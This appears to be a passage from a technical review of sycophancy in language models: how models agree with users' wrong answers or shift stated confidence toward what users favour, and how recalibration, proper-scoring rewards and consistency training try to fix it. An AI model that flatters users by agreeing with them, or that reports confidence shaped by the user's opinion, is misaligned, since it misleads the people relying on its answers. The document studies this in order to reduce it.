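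Some of a model's tendency to agree with users comes from the prompt, after training is finished. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Correcting only the preference data would not address this effect or most of what the earlier training stages contribute.

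### Does sycophantic training ruin calibration?

In one experiment, training a model to agree with wrong answers produced no statistically significant change in its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, gave Qwen3 8B a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to half a point for words that sounded certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 after it (p = 0.38).

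The "collapse" in the title is thus a prediction rather than a finding. Sahoo then applied a statistical correction, fitted on 200 of the questions, which reduced the error to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for a model fine-tuned on ordinary trivia. Sahoo reads the remaining gap as damage that the correction couldn't repair, but the original model had a higher error than both, at 0.060.

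The experiment also provides little evidence about user-dependent confidence, because it measured token probabilities on questions that didn't include a user's opinion. A model could pass that test and still express 95% confidence in whatever the user had just suggested.

### Correcting confidence after the model answers

Recalibration leaves the answer alone and replaces only the confidence figure. A common method, *Platt scaling*, takes a raw signal $Z$, such as the model's stated rating or the logarithm of its token probability, and turns it into an estimated chance $\hat{P}$ that the answer is right:

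$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = \alpha Z + \beta.$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Fewer than 100 can be enough.

SyRoUP, the correction that Sicilia and colleagues propose, adds terms for what the user did:

$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = \alpha Z + \gamma_1^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u} + Z\,\gamma_2^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u} + \beta.$$

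The vector $\mathbf{u}$ encodes four cases: the user made no suggestion, or made one with unstated, low, or high confidence. The $\gamma_1$ term shifts the estimate up or down for each case, and the $\gamma_2$ term changes how much weight the raw signal gets. If the ordinary formula gives 70%, a shift of +0.54 for confident users would raise the estimate to 80%, and a shift of −0.85 for hesitant users would lower it to 50%.

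Sicilia and colleagues compared the two formulas on forecasts of how conversations would end. The table gives the *Brier skill score*, the percentage of the variation in correctness that the confidence figures explain. Giving the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer would score zero.

| Raw signal | Calibrated users: Platt | Calibrated users: SyRoUP | Uncalibrated users: Platt | Uncalibrated users: SyRoUP |
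|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Token probability | −0.55 | 5.01 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Token probability, when the prompt also asks for confidence | −0.18 | 1.35 | −0.35 | −0.70 |

SyRoUP helped when the simulated users' stated certainty was calibrated. It gave no consistent benefit when users were right half the time regardless of how certain they said they were, because their stated certainty then carried no information. Even the best score in the table corresponds to only 5% of the variation being explained. On factual and reasoning questions, the gain was largest when every suggestion was right, from 2.0 to 13.1.

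A more basic limit is that the vector $\mathbf{u}$ doesn't record whether the model's answer matches the user's suggestion. In the earlier example, answers the assistant gave with 70% confidence were right 50% of the time when the user favoured them and 90% when she opposed them. If she is equally sure of herself in both cases, SyRoUP puts both in the same category and leaves their confidence at 70%. An extra term for agreement between the answer and the suggestion could separate the two cases. To fit it, a developer would need answers marked right or wrong from conversations with real users who favoured or opposed them, in realistic proportions.

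MTCal, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose for pushback, uses a small two-layer network to compute a confidence score from the average of the model's last hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes the next token. To train the network, the researchers group answers by conversation turn and raw confidence, then use each group's accuracy as the target. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's confidence score and that target, averaged over the turns of each conversation and then over all conversations.

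They also trained a version for low error across all turns combined. The table shows calibration error on TriviaQA after the user's first persuasive message.

| Model | Raw score (sequence likelihood) | Network trained on pooled turns | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.41% | 21.29% | 2.31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.38% | 14.48% | 3.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.46% | 16.42% | 9.15% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two columns. The same kind of network, trained on the same conversations but with the pooled average as its target, left most of Llama's second-turn error uncorrected.

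Even with good calibration, the confidence figures were not very informative. Llama's Brier score over all turns improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, and a constant "50%" would score 0.25. Since MTCal's calibration error is small, most of the remaining Brier score must come from weak discrimination between right and wrong answers.

MTCal needs whole conversations with every answer graded. It also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as GPT. It carried over well from TriviaQA to two other question sets. It is less clear whether it would carry over to other users, because in the training conversations the user always tried to persuade the model in the second turn. Real users also say "thanks" or ask for details, so a developer would have to group answers by what the user said as well as by turn.

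Corrections also depend on how the interface asks for confidence, so one fitted to a particular wording may be wrong for another. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Without any correction, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.94 and 0.96, far better than the small models did, though Sonnet and Flash each made fewer than ten errors. Rewording the request for confidence in the same answers changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of the ratings across the 80% line.

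### Rewarding honest confidence

Retraining can improve the confidence that the model states in the first place. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

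$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - \bigl(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{right}]\bigr)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
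| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.4275 |

A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some proper rules don't keep that incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero.

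Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had not just lowered its confidence on every answer but had become better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, the average calibration error was 0.21, against 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training.

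Other researchers have extended the idea. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who need different levels of confidence before they act. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-type penalty directly to the tokens that express confidence, and proves that the best policy is always to choose the confidence level closest to the true probability that the answer is correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence stated in a model's reasoning as well as in its answer.

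### Why the prompts need users in them

Damani and colleagues trained and tested their models on questions that included no user opinion. Their reward can't correct a fault that such prompts never trigger. A model could state a calibrated 70% confidence on such questions, raise it to 95% for users who favor the answer, and still receive the maximum reward in training.

Adding users' opinions to the prompts lets the same reward find the fault. Take the assistant that says "70%" to everyone, and suppose that half of its answers go to each group:

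| What the assistant states | Reward where users favoured the answer (50% right) | Reward where users opposed it (90% right) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to both groups | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The assistant now gains 0.04 points per answer by stating the right figure for each group. This is calibration within user groups, and it requires different training prompts but no new mathematics.

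Simulated users have to be realistic. If their suggestions are always wrong, the model gets the most reward by never believing them, and if they are always right, it learns to always believe them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a case of the latter, in which a model sees users supply correct answers to arithmetic problems, learns to confirm them, and then confirms users' wrong answers as well.

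A scoring rule also rewards a model for using the user's opinion, so it trains the model to report pooled confidence. In the earlier case of a user who is right 90% of the time and an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the assistant scores highest by always giving her answer, with 97% confidence when its own evidence agrees and 69% when it doesn't. She could still learn a good deal from the difference between those two figures, provided that she doesn't count her own opinion a second time.

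### Training for the reader's judgement

People may misread even an accurate confidence figure, so a developer could reward the model based on what readers conclude. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) first teach a model to express confidence within longer texts. A reader, or a second model simulating one, then uses the text to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. The model therefore gets a low reward if vague hedging leaves the reader unsure, or if a confident tone leads the reader to give a wrong answer high probability.

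In their formula, the forecast depends only on the question and the text. If it also depended on the reader's earlier opinion, the reward could penalize double counting. In the earlier example, a user and an assistant each had separate evidence that justified 70% confidence alone and 84% together. If the assistant says "84%" and the user counts her own opinion again, she reaches 93%, and the average reward is −0.47. If it says "70%, leaving your view aside", she reaches 84%, and the average reward rises to −0.43. Training on this reward could teach an assistant which figure to give each user. Its success would depend on how well the stand-in reader imitates real people's mistakes.

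### Training a model to disregard an opinion

*Consistency training* aims to make a model's confidence independent of the user's remarks. The developer writes each question twice, once plainly and once with a remark such as "I like answer A", then trains the model to give its answer to the plain version in both cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses fresh replies from the model itself as training targets, because replies from an older, weaker model can pass on that model's lower ability and outdated standards. In a follow-up, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a teacher model that sees the plain question guides a student model that sees the user's wrong suggestion.

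A model can be trained to give the same answer whether or not the user states an opinion. This training needs no labeled answers because the target is the model's own response to the same prompt with the opinion removed. For the same reason, it preserves the model's errors. The edited prompt must keep any evidence the user gives, or the model learns to disregard evidence as well as opinions.

The 2025 test measured how often the model picked the answer the user had suggested. An assistant could pass this test and still report 95% confidence to users who agree with its answer and 60% to users who don't. To prevent this, the target replies would have to include a confidence figure, and the test would have to compare that figure across users.

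### Robust or merely stubborn?

In both consistency papers, the user's suggestions are wrong, so a model that ignores every suggestion would get a perfect score for resisting them. The score therefore can't distinguish a robust model, which resists bad objections but accepts good ones, from a stubborn model that resists both.

Yao and colleagues measure the *gap*, which is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-odds, and the *push*, which is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The answer can switch to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on two models, and their gaps are 1 and 3. The model with the gap of 1 switches. The other keeps its answer, but its confidence in that answer over the suggested one falls from 95% to 73%. This second model would look robust on a test that counted only changed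 answers, although the suggestion moved it just as far. Yao and colleagues found that later training increases the gap, so a lower rate of switching doesn't show that a model gives users' claims less weight.

ConfChat, a companion to MTCal, adjusts each word the model writes by combining scores from the current turn with scores from the first. This kept accuracy fairly stable in a test where the messages were attempts to talk the model out of its answer. But the method favours first answers by design, which raises a similar doubt: a user with a good correction might find it harder to change the model's answer.

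A model's ability to be both robust and open to correction seems to depend on how much it may write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that with short replies, giving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When models have room to finish their reasoning, the two separate and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Testing models with "are you sure?" and one-word answers could therefore lead a developer to train away useful self-correction.

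The paper recommends reporting how often models correct wrong answers alongside how often they abandon right ones. Whether user objections improve overall accuracy depends on both rates and on the model's initial accuracy. If 80% of its answers were right, objections improve accuracy only if the rate at which it corrects wrong answers is more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. If 50% were right, the correction rate only has to be the higher of the two. Training against sycophancy should therefore include users who are right, users who are wrong and users who bring new evidence, and it should reward the model for changing its confidence by the right amount in each case.
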